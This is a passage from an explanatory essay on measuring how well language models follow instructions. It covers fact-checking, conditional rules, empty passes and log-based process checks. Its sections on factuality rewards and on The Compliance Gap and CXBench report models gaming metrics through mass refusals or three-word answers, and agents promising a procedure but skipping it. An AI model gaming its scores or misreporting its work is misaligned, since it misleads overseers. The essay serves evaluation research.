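| The company is replacing a water main | Yes | Supported |
| Mill Lane will have no water on 13 March | No | Supported, because the street and the date are both there |
| Station Road will have no water on 12 March | No | Supported, for the same reason |
| The water will be off for ten hours in each street | Yes | Unsupported, because "ten" is not there |
| Cloudy tap water is usually harmless | No, although it is true | Unsupported |

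The correct score is two out of five, or 40%. The careless checker's score of 60% is close to this because its false passes and false fails partly cancel. It judges only two claims correctly, the ones about the main and the cloudy water.

**Splitting** a text into claims is harder than cutting it at the full stops. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the splitter must replace "none" with "no water" in "Station Road will have none on 12 March". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a language model first splits each sentence. It then replaces pronouns and other vague references, restores missing links of time and cause, adds any necessary context, and checks that each claim is concrete enough to verify.

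Splitting a response into claims can work well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers inspected 410 claims from 15 responses. They found one that misreported the response and 13 that made no sense without their context, and noticed three missing claims.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for VeriScore, a widely used checker. Two annotators reviewed 300 of the claims it had extracted and agreed that 24 were not claims. From one biography of a singer, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. It also counted near-duplicates separately, and when it processed the same responses twice, it produced identical lists for fewer than half of them.

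Audits can easily miss claims that the splitter dropped. For *GANDR* (2026), a system that checks legal answers, law-trained annotators labelled only the claims that the system had extracted, so they could not assess any that it had left out. If a splitter dropped the sentence about Mill Lane, the tenants would still get the wrong date even if every later step worked perfectly.

**Finding evidence.** SAFE, an older checker that *ElementCheck* (2026) describes, searches the web separately for each claim. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it made about 107 searches per text, compared with 19 for VeriScore and about three for their own system, EAVer. EAVer groups related claims, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and reuses what it finds. For the landlord's letter, it would probably group the claims about Mill Lane and Station Road and search for the notice once.

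When many checkers find no evidence for a true claim, they give it the same label as a false one. Amatya and colleagues checked claims in model-written biographies first against web search results, then against each person's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote at length, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, although the biographies were the same. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

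A model can still misjudge a claim when the right page is among the search results. Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and human annotators labelled them. Six models then judged most of these claims. When given the deciding passage, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.31. When they had to find the evidence among extracts from up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. The scores of the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, fell only slightly.

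Claims that something does not exist are especially hard to check. If the letter assured tenants that no other street would lose its water, there might be no document that says so. *GANDR* lists such claims as a known weakness.

The annotators who audited VeriScore also judged whether the search results supported each claim. Where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The researchers had chosen roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so the overall agreement of 84% would be different on an ordinary text.

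Zheng and colleagues report much less favourable results. They tested checkers on a benchmark with human labels, where SAFE wrongly accepted 66% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and EAVer 36%.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because one percentage is a share of accepted claims and the other is a share of unsupported ones. The auditors also saw only the evidence that VeriScore had retrieved, so they did not mark it down for relying on a misleading page. Zheng and colleagues compared the final verdicts with the benchmark's labels, so their result is the better guide to how many errors would reach a reader.

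For *GANDR*, annotators labelled 148 legal claims. The system caught 88% of the claims they thought needed attention, and 80% of the claims it flagged did need it. It was much worse at naming the problem, agreeing with the annotators only 46% of the time when it had to choose between "supported", "partly supported", "unsupported" and "miscited".

Checkers may also do worst on the claims that matter most. All six models in the Japanese study were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on background details. The gap was statistically significant for three of the models.

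All these error rates assume that the human verdicts are right, which is doubtful for difficult claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. Among the claims, the researchers had hidden some with known answers, most of them sentences they had altered to contain an error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI checkers, the specialists judged 90.9% correctly.

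SAFE and VeriScore, which mostly match claims with short extracts, scored 55.9% and 52.5% on the resulting benchmark. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, searches for documents, queries each one in detail and searches again if necessary. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because the specialists had revised the benchmark's labels after reading the arguments it produced. But a system that reads whole documents should have an advantage on research reports, because the evidence for their claims is rarely in a single sentence.

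**Adding up.** The usual score is *precision*. If a text contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them,

precision = S / T

This formula gives every claim the same weight. If the landlord's letter also included five correct facts from the notice, such as the company's name and telephone number, its precision would rise from 40% to 70%, even though the streets would still be swapped. If the letter contained only the sentence about the water main, its precision would be 100%.

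Amatya and colleagues found models doing both. They asked one model, which had been trained for factuality, for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him and added some true remarks about what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the training reward, where the maximum is just under 1. Another model wrote biographies that averaged about three words, and it had the highest precision of the six models compared.

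Some checkers try to penalise short answers with a second measure:

recall = min(1, S / K)

K is a target number of supported claims, often the median for a group of models. A text with K supported claims gets full marks, whichever claims they are, so a letter could reach the target with facts about the water company without telling the tenants to boil their water. Amatya and colleagues found that changing K could move the combined score of identical responses by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

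Someone has to decide what is important before a judge can check whether anything important is missing. The landlord could list the dates, the streets and the advice to boil water, and have a judge look for each. This turns one vague instruction into several clearer ones, but the check will miss anything he forgets to list.

A text can also mislead without containing a false claim. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes texts that use only true statements but arrange them to suggest false causes. Suppose a letter tells tenants that the landlord complained to the company, and then that the company shut off the water. If the complaint came after the shut-off, both statements are true, but their order suggests that the complaint led to the shut-off. Existing claim-by-claim checkers and models that read the whole text scored below 65% at telling such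 texts from honest ones, where guessing would score 50%.

A program also needs a rule for turning a score into a decision about whether the text followed the instruction. The landlord wants every date to be right, so the natural rule is to fail the letter if any claim fails. If a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, and its errors are independent, a letter with five claims, all true, passes only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A report with 20 claims, all true, passes only 12% of the time.

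### Why truth is an awkward thing to ask for

Suppose the landlord sends a correct letter on Monday, and on Wednesday the company postpones the work by a day. The letter is now false by the time the tenants need it. A checker that runs on Thursday would reject it, although the model's output was correct when it was sent. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, such as whether a certain app exists for a new headset. They therefore attached a date to every label, and a claim counts as supported only if the evidence supported it on that date.

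The verdict also depends on which sources count. Niwa and colleagues allowed evidence only from a list of 1,397 web domains, which included government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites because these might already contain the verdicts. Their choices are sensible, but someone who trusted other sources could reach different verdicts on the same claims. The landlord also has to choose which source to trust if the company's website and its printed notice differ.

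An instruction to be accurate tests what a model knows as well as its willingness to comply. A model that has never seen the notice can't get the dates right by trying harder, and a careless model may guess them correctly. The safest way to avoid a false statement is to make none. KnowRL, a training method, rewards a model more for declining to answer than for answering wrongly. When Amatya and colleagues put 500 factual questions to a model trained with KnowRL and released by its developers, it declined 93% of them, compared with 10% before the training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure ignored declined questions.

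The judge also needs the relevant facts. The two commercial models in the Japanese study scored at most 0.60 without any evidence, and about 0.75 or more when they had the passage that settled the question. A judge given no evidence may therefore reject a correct statement because it lacks the fact needed to confirm it.

### Does truth belong to instruction following?

Researchers who build tests of instruction following disagree about whether to test for truth as well. He, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark with prompts and scoring criteria written by experts, to concentrate on core instruction following, so they avoided prompts that overlap with other abilities, such as factuality.

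The best argument for their choice is that a low score should show what went wrong. A model that ignores instructions needs different training from one that follows them but lacks the facts, and the second may need only a search tool. The argument is especially strong for AdvancedIF because its writers kept only prompts on which a model had failed. If they had included questions of fact, many of the prompts they kept might have been ones with obscure answers. Leaving out facts also makes a benchmark cheaper to build and maintain. Checking each claim by hand cost Niwa and colleagues about $7.50, and some of their labels will need updating.

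RECAST, by Guo and colleagues, makes the opposite choice and includes factuality constraints, with the example "Include only medically verified items." The case for including them is that people ask for correct information and often care about it more than anything else in the prompt. A health leaflet with the right length and tone is still bad if it recommends a treatment that doesn't work, yet it would get full marks on a test that ignored factuality.

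However, RECAST's definition is less demanding than its example. It covers responses that must "focus on verifiable facts or imaginative content". A judge could apply that by checking that a text reads like a factual account and not a story, without checking whether any of it is true. The judge's prompt also supplies no retrieved evidence. It includes a worked example in which a poem must be by Li Bai, an eighth-century Chinese poet, and the judge is supposed to answer yes because it recognises the poem. Memory is enough for a famous poem, but probably not for recognising every medically verified treatment.

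A reasonable line might separate faithfulness to a supplied document from truth in general. The landlord attached the notice, so the model needs no outside knowledge to follow his clause about dates and streets. A letter that swaps the streets has failed to follow the clause, but a letter that copies a misprint from the notice has still followed it, and the company is to blame for the error. Benchmarks could test this kind of faithfulness without taking on the whole problem of truth, because the document fixes both the source and the date. They could not test "Include only medically verified items" in the same way unless the user also supplied a list of verified items.

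## Why are conditional instructions hard to check?

One of the landlord's clauses requires a letter to include the emergency number if the tenant has reported a medical need. Instructions like this have the form "if A, then B", where A is the trigger and B is the required behaviour. Checking one means determining separately whether A holds and whether the model did B. Code may be able to check both, one or neither.

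| | Code can check the behaviour | Code can't check the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Code can detect the trigger** | If the message contains a number, answer in French | If the tenant's record has "medical need" ticked, sound reassuring |
| **Code can't detect the trigger** | If the tenant describes a medical need, include the emergency number | If the user seems upset, be gentler |

To check the French example, a tester needs a way to recognise French and a rule for whether "two" counts as a number, but ordinary cases are clear. "Be gentler" is harder to check than it looks because it requires a comparison. The reply has to be gentler than the one the model would have written to a calm user, and that reply doesn't exist unless a tester asks the model for it.

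The landlord's clause belongs in the top row if a ticked box in the tenant's record shows that it applies. If the only evidence is an email in which a tenant mentions her home dialysis, the clause belongs in the other row, because the checker has to understand the email.

Sometimes the condition depends on the response itself. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper". A checker can check both the length and the keyword from the response alone. But a model can avoid having to include the keyword by keeping its response to 100 words or fewer.

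### Empty passes

Suppose the landlord sends 100 letters, 5 of them to tenants who have reported a medical need, and an instruction applies only to those 5. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The other 95 letters therefore pass regardless of what they say, and each is an *empty pass*.

| Model | Score if the rule means "if" | Score if it also means "only if" | Number included when needed | Number included when not needed |
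|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adds the number | 95% | 95% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 95 |
| Always adds the number | 100% | 5% | 5 of 5 | 95 of 95 |
| Adds it only when needed | 100% | 100% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 95 |

The model that never adds the number scores 95%, even though it fails every tenant the rule was meant to protect. A model that always adds it scores 100% if the rule allows the number in other cases too, and 5% if it doesn't. People often hear "if" as "if and only if", which linguists call conditional perfection. A child who hears "If you finish your homework, you can watch television" will assume that unfinished homework means no television.

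The landlord's intended reading depends on his reasons for the instruction. If the number reaches a small team that helps vulnerable residents, printing it in every letter could overwhelm them, but if it is just useful information, the extra copies do no harm. A test can't determine which reading he intends, so it would help if he said.

Engineers who verify hardware designs have known about empty passes for decades. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which is true of any system that never produces a request. This is called *vacuity*, or "antecedent failure" in older terminology. The paper cites an earlier finding that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem.

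Commercial verification tools now routinely look for vacuous passes. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the hand-written checks around AI agents have no equivalent test, so the same mistake recurs there unnoticed.

### Which rates should a test report?

A test of a conditional instruction should report how often the model does B when the trigger holds and how often it does B when the trigger doesn't hold, with the number of cases behind each rate. The second rate is useful even if the user meant "if" and not "only if", because it shows whether the model responded to the trigger or did B every time.

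In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models apply a user's preferences when they suit a message and when they don't. They gave models the stored preferences of ten invented users, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and asked for formal messages to people such as tax officials. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited which message. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 applied nearly the same share of the suitable preferences (88.7% and 87.3%), but Gemini also applied 86.5% of the unsuitable ones, compared with 41.0% for GPT-5.2.

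The difference between the first rate and the second summarizes them in one number. It is 100 points for a perfect model and zero for a model that always or never does B. The difference shouldn't replace the two rates, because models that behave very differently can score about the same. In BenchPreS, it was 13.1 points for gpt-oss-120b and 11.3 for Mistral 7B, although gpt-oss-120b applied 87.4% of the suitable preferences and Mistral 7B only 49.8%.

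Both rates also depend on correct trigger labels. Suppose a model judge reads the tenants' emails, finds all 5 medical needs, and wrongly reports a medical need in 5 of the other 95 emails. A model that handles every letter correctly will appear to include the number in only 5 of 10 triggered cases. The judge was right about 95% of the tenants, but its errors halved the model's score because real triggers were rare. Yoon and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having people label the cases and by leaving out those where judgments might vary. This makes their rates more trustworthy but leaves borderline triggers untested.

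### What do n successes prove?

The landlord may want a rule that covers every letter the model will write for him. Like the claim that a program halts on every input, such a rule covers inputs that nobody has tried yet.

Suppose the model fails on a share p of triggered cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n successes:

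(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than this bound, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

Only triggered cases count towards n. The landlord's 100 letters contain 5, and for such a small n the exact formula gives a bound of 45%. Even if the model included the number all five times, it might still leave it out for nearly half of such tenants. To lower the bound to 1%, he would need about 300 triggered cases without a failure. If only 5% of tenants have a medical need, that means about 6,000 randomly chosen letters.

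The bound covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Inventing 300 tenants with medical needs would save him a lot of work, but if they all write "I have a medical need", 300 successes prove nothing about a tenant who writes in Polish, or one who asks how she will clean her son's feeding tube. They also prove nothing about the next version of the model.

When code can check both the trigger and the behaviour, the landlord can run the checker on each letter before he sends it, so he doesn't have to extrapolate.

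### Conditional rules in real prompts

Qi and colleagues built AgentIF to test how well models follow instructions for AI agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. They combined user requests with the standing instructions of 50 agents, 40 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 10 from industry. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and contain 8,415 constraints in total.

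They divided the constraints by how the prompt presents them. A *vanilla* constraint always applies, as in "Answer in Chinese". A *condition* constraint applies only when its trigger holds. An *example* constraint is implied by sample answers, as when samples in JSON suggest that the model should use JSON.

Even identifying the conditional instructions took judgment, because prompts sometimes state a rule without an "if" although it makes sense for only one kind of response. Qi and colleagues used a language model to extract the constraints and told it to supply the missing condition in such cases. Human annotators then checked the results.

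| Constraints satisfied | Lowest of 15 models | GPT-4o | Highest of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 45.6% | 58.0% | 59.8% |
| Condition | 24.3% | 35.1% | 41.5% |
| Example | 50.5% | 80.8% | 87.0% |

Every model in the test did worst on conditions, though all of them date from 2025 or earlier and current models may do much better. This weakness hardly affects the overall scores. A model's overall score is the share of all scored constraints it satisfied, so it is a weighted average of the three rows. Weights of about 81%, 9% and 10% reproduce every model's published overall score to within 0.3 points, which implies that only about one scored constraint in eleven was conditional. If GPT-4o had failed all of the conditional ones, its overall score would have been only about three points lower.

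Qi and colleagues also write that conditional constraints account for about 42.6% of real-world applications. That figure is presumably a measure of something else, perhaps the share of applications that contain at least one conditional constraint.

To score a conditional constraint, AgentIF first asks GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about the trigger. If the answer is no, it leaves the constraint out of the score. This prevents a model from passing just because the condition didn't apply, but it doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that put the emergency number in all 100 letters would get full marks.

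The researchers then examined why four of the models failed. They took each conditional constraint that a model had broken, deleted the condition so that the rule always applied, and ran the model again. If it now complied, they concluded that it had misjudged whether the condition was met. Such misjudgments explained over 30% of the failures. In the rest, the model couldn't follow the rule even without a condition.

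The method can attribute the judge's mistakes to the model. Suppose GPT-4o, the judge, wrongly decides that a tenant has a medical need, and the model correctly leaves out the number. AgentIF records a failure. When the researchers delete the condition, the model includes the number, so they wrongly conclude that it had misjudged whether the condition applied.

Some evidence suggests that models test a condition and choose a response in separate steps. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three small open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They copied a model's internal activity at one layer from one prompt into its run on another. In the middle layers, the copied activity carried whether the condition was true, regardless of which animal the rule attached to it, while in later layers it carried the animal. The middle-layer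 result held in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language. These rules are very simple, and models may handle conditions differently in a 1,700-word agent prompt.

### Rewarding only the branch that applies

Conditions also cause trouble in training, where a common reward is the average score over all the constraints in a prompt. Suppose the landlord's rule is to include the number if the tenant has a medical need and otherwise to leave it out. If the two branches are scored as separate constraints, every letter satisfies one and breaks the other. A letter therefore scores 0.5 with or without the number, and the model doesn't learn when to include it.

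LSRIF, Ren and colleagues' method for constraints that depend on one another, avoids this by having GPT-4.1 decide which branch applies. Code or a trained reward model then checks the constraints in that branch, and only those count toward the reward. Adding an "otherwise" branch also gives every case something to check, so a response can't pass merely because the condition wasn't met.

In their formula, GPT-4.1 decides from the input alone whether an instruction's condition is met. That is enough for the tenant's record, but one of their example instructions depends on whether the word "error" appears in the output. Code could easily search the output for the word, but no judge could tell from the input whether it will appear.

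Their training data contains 10,574 conditional structures, 17,510 parallel ones and 10,435 sequential ones. To test the effect of the branch rule, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the rule, the model's score fell from 71.5 to 67.9 on IFEval, from 47 to 44 on CFBench (a broader test of constraints), and from 14.3 to 11.3 on a set of arithmetic puzzles. This is only indirect evidence about conditional instructions, because IFEval contains none.

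A more direct test used the part of ComplexBench that nests choices and sequences inside one another. On instructions nested three levels deep, LSRIF raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 54.7 to 69.1 and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 40.0 to 45.9. Five of the six models trained with LSRIF also improved on AgentIF, by 0.6 to 8.7 points, while the sixth lost half a point. Few of AgentIF's scored constraints are conditional, so those gains may not reflect better handling of conditions.

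### ContractEval

A long procedure may contain many triggers, and a checker has to know which ones apply before it can say what the model should have done. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ContractEval*, make this a separate step. Suppose the landlord's full procedure is to look up the tenant's record, add the emergency number and alert the caretaker if it shows a medical need, then send the letter, and never disclose one tenant's health to another. ContractEval would handle it as follows:

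1. **List the obligations.** It turns the procedure into a graph, with a node for each obligation and arrows for those that depend on others. Rules that apply throughout, such as the one about privacy, go on a separate list.
2. **Keep the active ones.** For a tenant with no medical need, it drops the number and the caretaker. It keeps the record lookup, because the choice of branch depends on it.
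3. **Describe what happened.** A language model turns the response, or a log of the model's actions, into a second graph. Each step must cite a passage as evidence, and the program discards any step whose evidence isn't there.
4. **Match the two.** A program scores each pair of expected and observed steps by the words they share, discards weak pairs, and finds the best one-to-one matching.
5. **Score the result.** The two main scores are

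 recall = matched required obligations / all required obligations

 precision = matched observed steps / all observed steps

Recall drops when the number is left out for a tenant who needs it, and precision drops when it is added for a tenant who doesn't. Neither formula includes inactive obligations, so they can't produce empty passes. Separate scores cover step order, branch choice, general rules and output format, and the lowest score indicates the kind of fault.

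Singh and colleagues tested this on ten written procedures from areas such as customer service and patient intake. They prepared 200 correct executions and made six faulty versions of each. Each version had one fault: a missing step, a wrong branch, two steps in the wrong order, an extra step, a broken general rule or an invalid output.

| Evaluator | Correct verdicts | Correct executions rejected | Faults missed |
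|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges with the response only (average of four) | 49.5% | 2.6% | 58.4% |
| Model judges with the log as well (average of four) | 57.0% | 4.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the log | 75.1% | 0% | 29.0% |
| ContractEval, with GPT-5.4 describing what happened | 98.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| ContractEval, with hand-checked graphs throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect score mainly confirms that the scoring rules work, because the hand-checked graphs already identify each step. The 98.2% is more informative, though it also relied on hand-checked lists of what the model should have done. When GPT-5.4 had to list all the obligations in a procedure from its text, it found only 55% of them, and 32% of the ones it listed were right.

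The experiment shows less about conditional instructions than it seems to. Eight of the ten procedures contain no branches, and a request activated on average 10.2 of a procedure's 11.4 obligations, so few obligations had to be excluded as inapplicable. Wrong branches were also among the easiest faults to catch, since they usually change the final answer. GPT-5.4 with the log labelled all 200 of them correctly, while ContractEval with GPT-5.4 labelled 180 correctly and the other 20 as missing steps. ContractEval's large advantage was on skipped and reordered steps, which matter most for instructed procedures. The GPT-5.4 judge correctly labelled only 50 of 200 skipped steps and 14 of 200 reorderings.

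### Missed triggers and false alarms

Other recent tests measure both kinds of error directly. In one of them, *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions something early in a conversation, such as a cello in the boot of a taxi, and much later says that they have arrived. The model should remind them about the cello without being asked. In the negative version, the problem has gone away by then and the model should stay silent.

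GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort gave the reminder in 98.2% of the positive cases but correctly withheld it in only 43.9% of the negative ones. GPT-4o, a much older model, gave it in 62.9% of the positive cases and withheld it in 82.7% of the negative ones. Subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct reminders gives about 42 points for GPT-5.2 and 46 for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the negative cases cover only three of the five kinds of situation in the test, but GPT-5.2's much higher rate of correct reminders seems to come largely from giving reminders more often.

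Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may learn to remind people every time. In their own results, however, reasoning explains little of the problem. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 still stayed silent in only 42.9% of the cases where no reminder was needed. Switching reasoning on raised its correct reminders from 89.8% to 98.2% and left its false alarms almost unchanged.

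Models are also more likely to miss a trigger when they have another task to do. GPT-4o's score on the positive cases fell from 62.9% to 22.3% when the user added an unrelated request to the message that should have prompted the reminder. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found a similar effect for instructions that apply at a particular point in the response, such as ending with a set phrase. Adding another task caused some of the largest drops in compliance for these instructions, but barely affected compliance with a ban on certain words, which applies throughout.

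The most demanding recent test is *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026). It tests stored user preferences, which are in effect standing rules whose conditions nobody has stated. In each of its 1,227 pairs of situations, the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The preference should guide the answer if the user has plenty of credit, but not if they have only enough for the self-service urn.

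When eight models from 2026 chose from four prepared replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and in at least 71% they applied the preference both times. Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply for the user with little credit, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. The size of the gap is uncertain because a model judge scored the written answers and the two formats have different scoring rules, but a test in which models only choose a reply would still miss much of the problem.

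Telling models to be selective about which preferences they apply helps much more in some tests than in others. In BenchPreS, an explicit instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences cut the share of them that Gemini 3 Pro applied from 86.5% to 12.8%, and the model still applied 84.9% of the suitable ones. In PairPref, a similar instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success on written pairs only from 17.9% to 26.8%. This is probably because BenchPreS uses clear cases, such as emojis in a letter to a tax official, while PairPref requires the model to work out from context that a preference no longer fits.

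Missed triggers are much easier to find when the required behaviour leaves a record. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) studied *skills*, files of specialist instructions that an agent should open when a task calls for them. It counted a skill as used only if the session's log showed the agent reading the whole file. With the same software and skills available, GPT-5.5 opened them in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none.

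## Can anyone verify that a model reasoned or worked as instructed?

Some instructions about process are easy to check with a log of the files an agent has opened. The landlord's last condition, to consider three openings before choosing one, is also about process, but such a log may not show whether the model followed it, because a model can consider openings without using any files.

An agent acts through *tools*, such as a program that opens a file or sends an email, and the software around the model records each use in a *tool-call log*. A *reasoning model* also writes a *reasoning trace*, a working text that comes before its final answer. Suppose the landlord gives an agent his tenants' records and these instructions:

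| Instruction | What it governs | Where the evidence is | What code can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open each tenant's record individually" | Actions | The tool-call log | Which records the agent opened, in what order and how many at a time |
| "Reason in French" | The form of the trace | The trace | Its language, length and format |
| "Weigh three openings before choosing one" | The reasoning itself | Nowhere directly | Whether three openings appear, but not whether they affected the choice |

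### What a log can settle

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, wrote a language for rules about tool-call logs. Each entry in the log gives the tool's name, its inputs, its result and its place in the sequence. The rules use *temporal logic*, which adds symbols such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. For example,

G(search → F cite)

means that whenever the agent searches, it must cite something later. A run with no searches passes emptily, so anyone who wants a search has to require it in a separate rule.

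The landlord's instruction about records is just as easy to write down. For each letter the agent sends, the checker looks for an earlier entry in which the agent opened only that tenant's record. It doesn't have to interpret the letter or the record.

Elkoussy and Perez combine the rules into a score:

compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)

If the landlord gives a weight of 3 to opening the record and 1 each to sending the letter and alerting the caretaker, an agent that skips only the record scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. He chooses the weights, and different weights could change which of two agents scores higher.

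Software can enforce some of these rules before an action happens. For example, it can block a letter if the agent hasn't opened the tenant's record. It can't enforce "alert the caretaker at some point" this way, because the agent can still comply until the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures requiring 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had uninformative names, so a model couldn't guess the procedure from them. Every model did worst on the overall order of the steps. Five of the seven models complied better when the software blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model insisted.

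The researchers also trained a small model, using the compliance score as half of its reward. Its accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on kinds of procedure absent from its training. This kind of reward is harder to cheat than a search for "sorry" because the software writes the log, so the model can't add an entry without making the call.

But an agent could open all 20 records and then ignore them. As a partial remedy, Elkoussy and Perez require every identifier, file path and number in the answer to appear in the output of some tool. This catches details the model made up or remembered from training. It would still accept a letter that gives Mill Lane the date for Station Road, because both dates are in the notice.

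### Right outcome, wrong procedure

Suppose a customer phones her bank to report a payment she didn't authorise, and the bank requires written confirmation of such reports. Under US rules, the bank must tell her this during the call and give her the address for sending it. Two AI agents each handle this same call and file identical disputes, but only one tells her about the written confirmation. Anyone who looks only at the bank's database will think both did the job properly.

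This is the opening example in *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents. *CXBench* has 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, with a language model playing the customer. It turns the relevant regulations into 53 *rule cards*. Each card gives the source of a rule, when it applies, what the agent must do, and what in the record would show that the agent did it.

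Code checks rules about order and authority, such as whether the customer confirmed a draft before anyone submitted it. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks rules about meaning, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. The process passes only if it satisfies both sets of rules.

| Result of 840 runs by seven models | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, compliant process | 116 | 13.8% |
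| Right outcome, non-compliant process | 466 | 55.5% |
| Wrong outcome | 258 | 30.7% |

A test of outcomes alone would accept 582 of these runs, four in five of them wrongly. In banking, agents reached the right outcome in 94.3% of runs, but reached it and followed the rules in only 5.7%. Adding the process check also separates models with the same outcome score. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both got the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 13.3%. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which also grades how agents work, calls a right outcome reached without following the rules "corrupt success".

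Code found violations in only 137 of the 466 false passes, while the judge found them in 428, including all 329 that the code had accepted. The code missed so many because many of the agents' duties were to tell the customer something. The log holds every message, but a program can't read a message well enough to decide whether it explains the customer's rights.

The result therefore depends heavily on the judge. An expert reviewed 120 runs by one model and agreed with the judge on 106 of them. The expert would have accepted 4 of the 87 runs the judge rejected and rejected 10 of the 33 it accepted. If the judge makes similar errors elsewhere, the true share of fully compliant runs is probably lower than 13.8%. But Yu and colleagues had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge's instructions, so the judge may be less accurate on other runs. The experts were software engineers, and the researchers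 point out that breaking one of the benchmark's rules does not prove a breach of the law.

Code still checks rules about order better than a model judge does. In the ContractEval experiment, the GPT-5.4 judge failed to identify most of the reordered steps even when it had the whole log. Software can also make some violations impossible. In CXBench's standard mode, the agent has no tool for submitting a form. The software submits the draft only after the customer has confirmed it, and only if the details match.

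### Fifty files and a batch tool

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author paper, measured how often agents promise to follow a procedure and then don't. The six models in its main experiment all date from 2025 or earlier.

The agents had to check 50 files. They could open the files one at a time or use a tool that processed them all in a batch, and the log recorded which they did. Shin ran ten sessions per model with each of four versions of the prompt. The table gives the average share of files that each model opened individually.

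| Model | "Check these files" | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "Do NOT batch read" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 60% | 70% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | 48% | 0% |

Shin emphasises the first column, where the models opened no files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

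The last column makes the result less alarming. "Check these files" doesn't by itself forbid a batch tool, and when the prompt explicitly forbade one, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o still opened none. So most of these models could follow the procedure, but they used a batch tool unless firmly told not to. A landlord who cares about the method should probably tell the agent both what to do and what not to do.

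Removing the batch tool also worked, raising the average share of files opened individually from 0% to 74.7% in a test with three models. A single mid-session correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it under the default prompt.

Compliance also depended on the kind of procedure. The models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time, even though that task had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin attributes this difference to developers training models on people's preferences between texts, since a written reason makes the text look better but masking data first makes no visible difference. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how the models were rewarded, and models may simply write down reasons readily.

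### Could a careful reader tell from the text?

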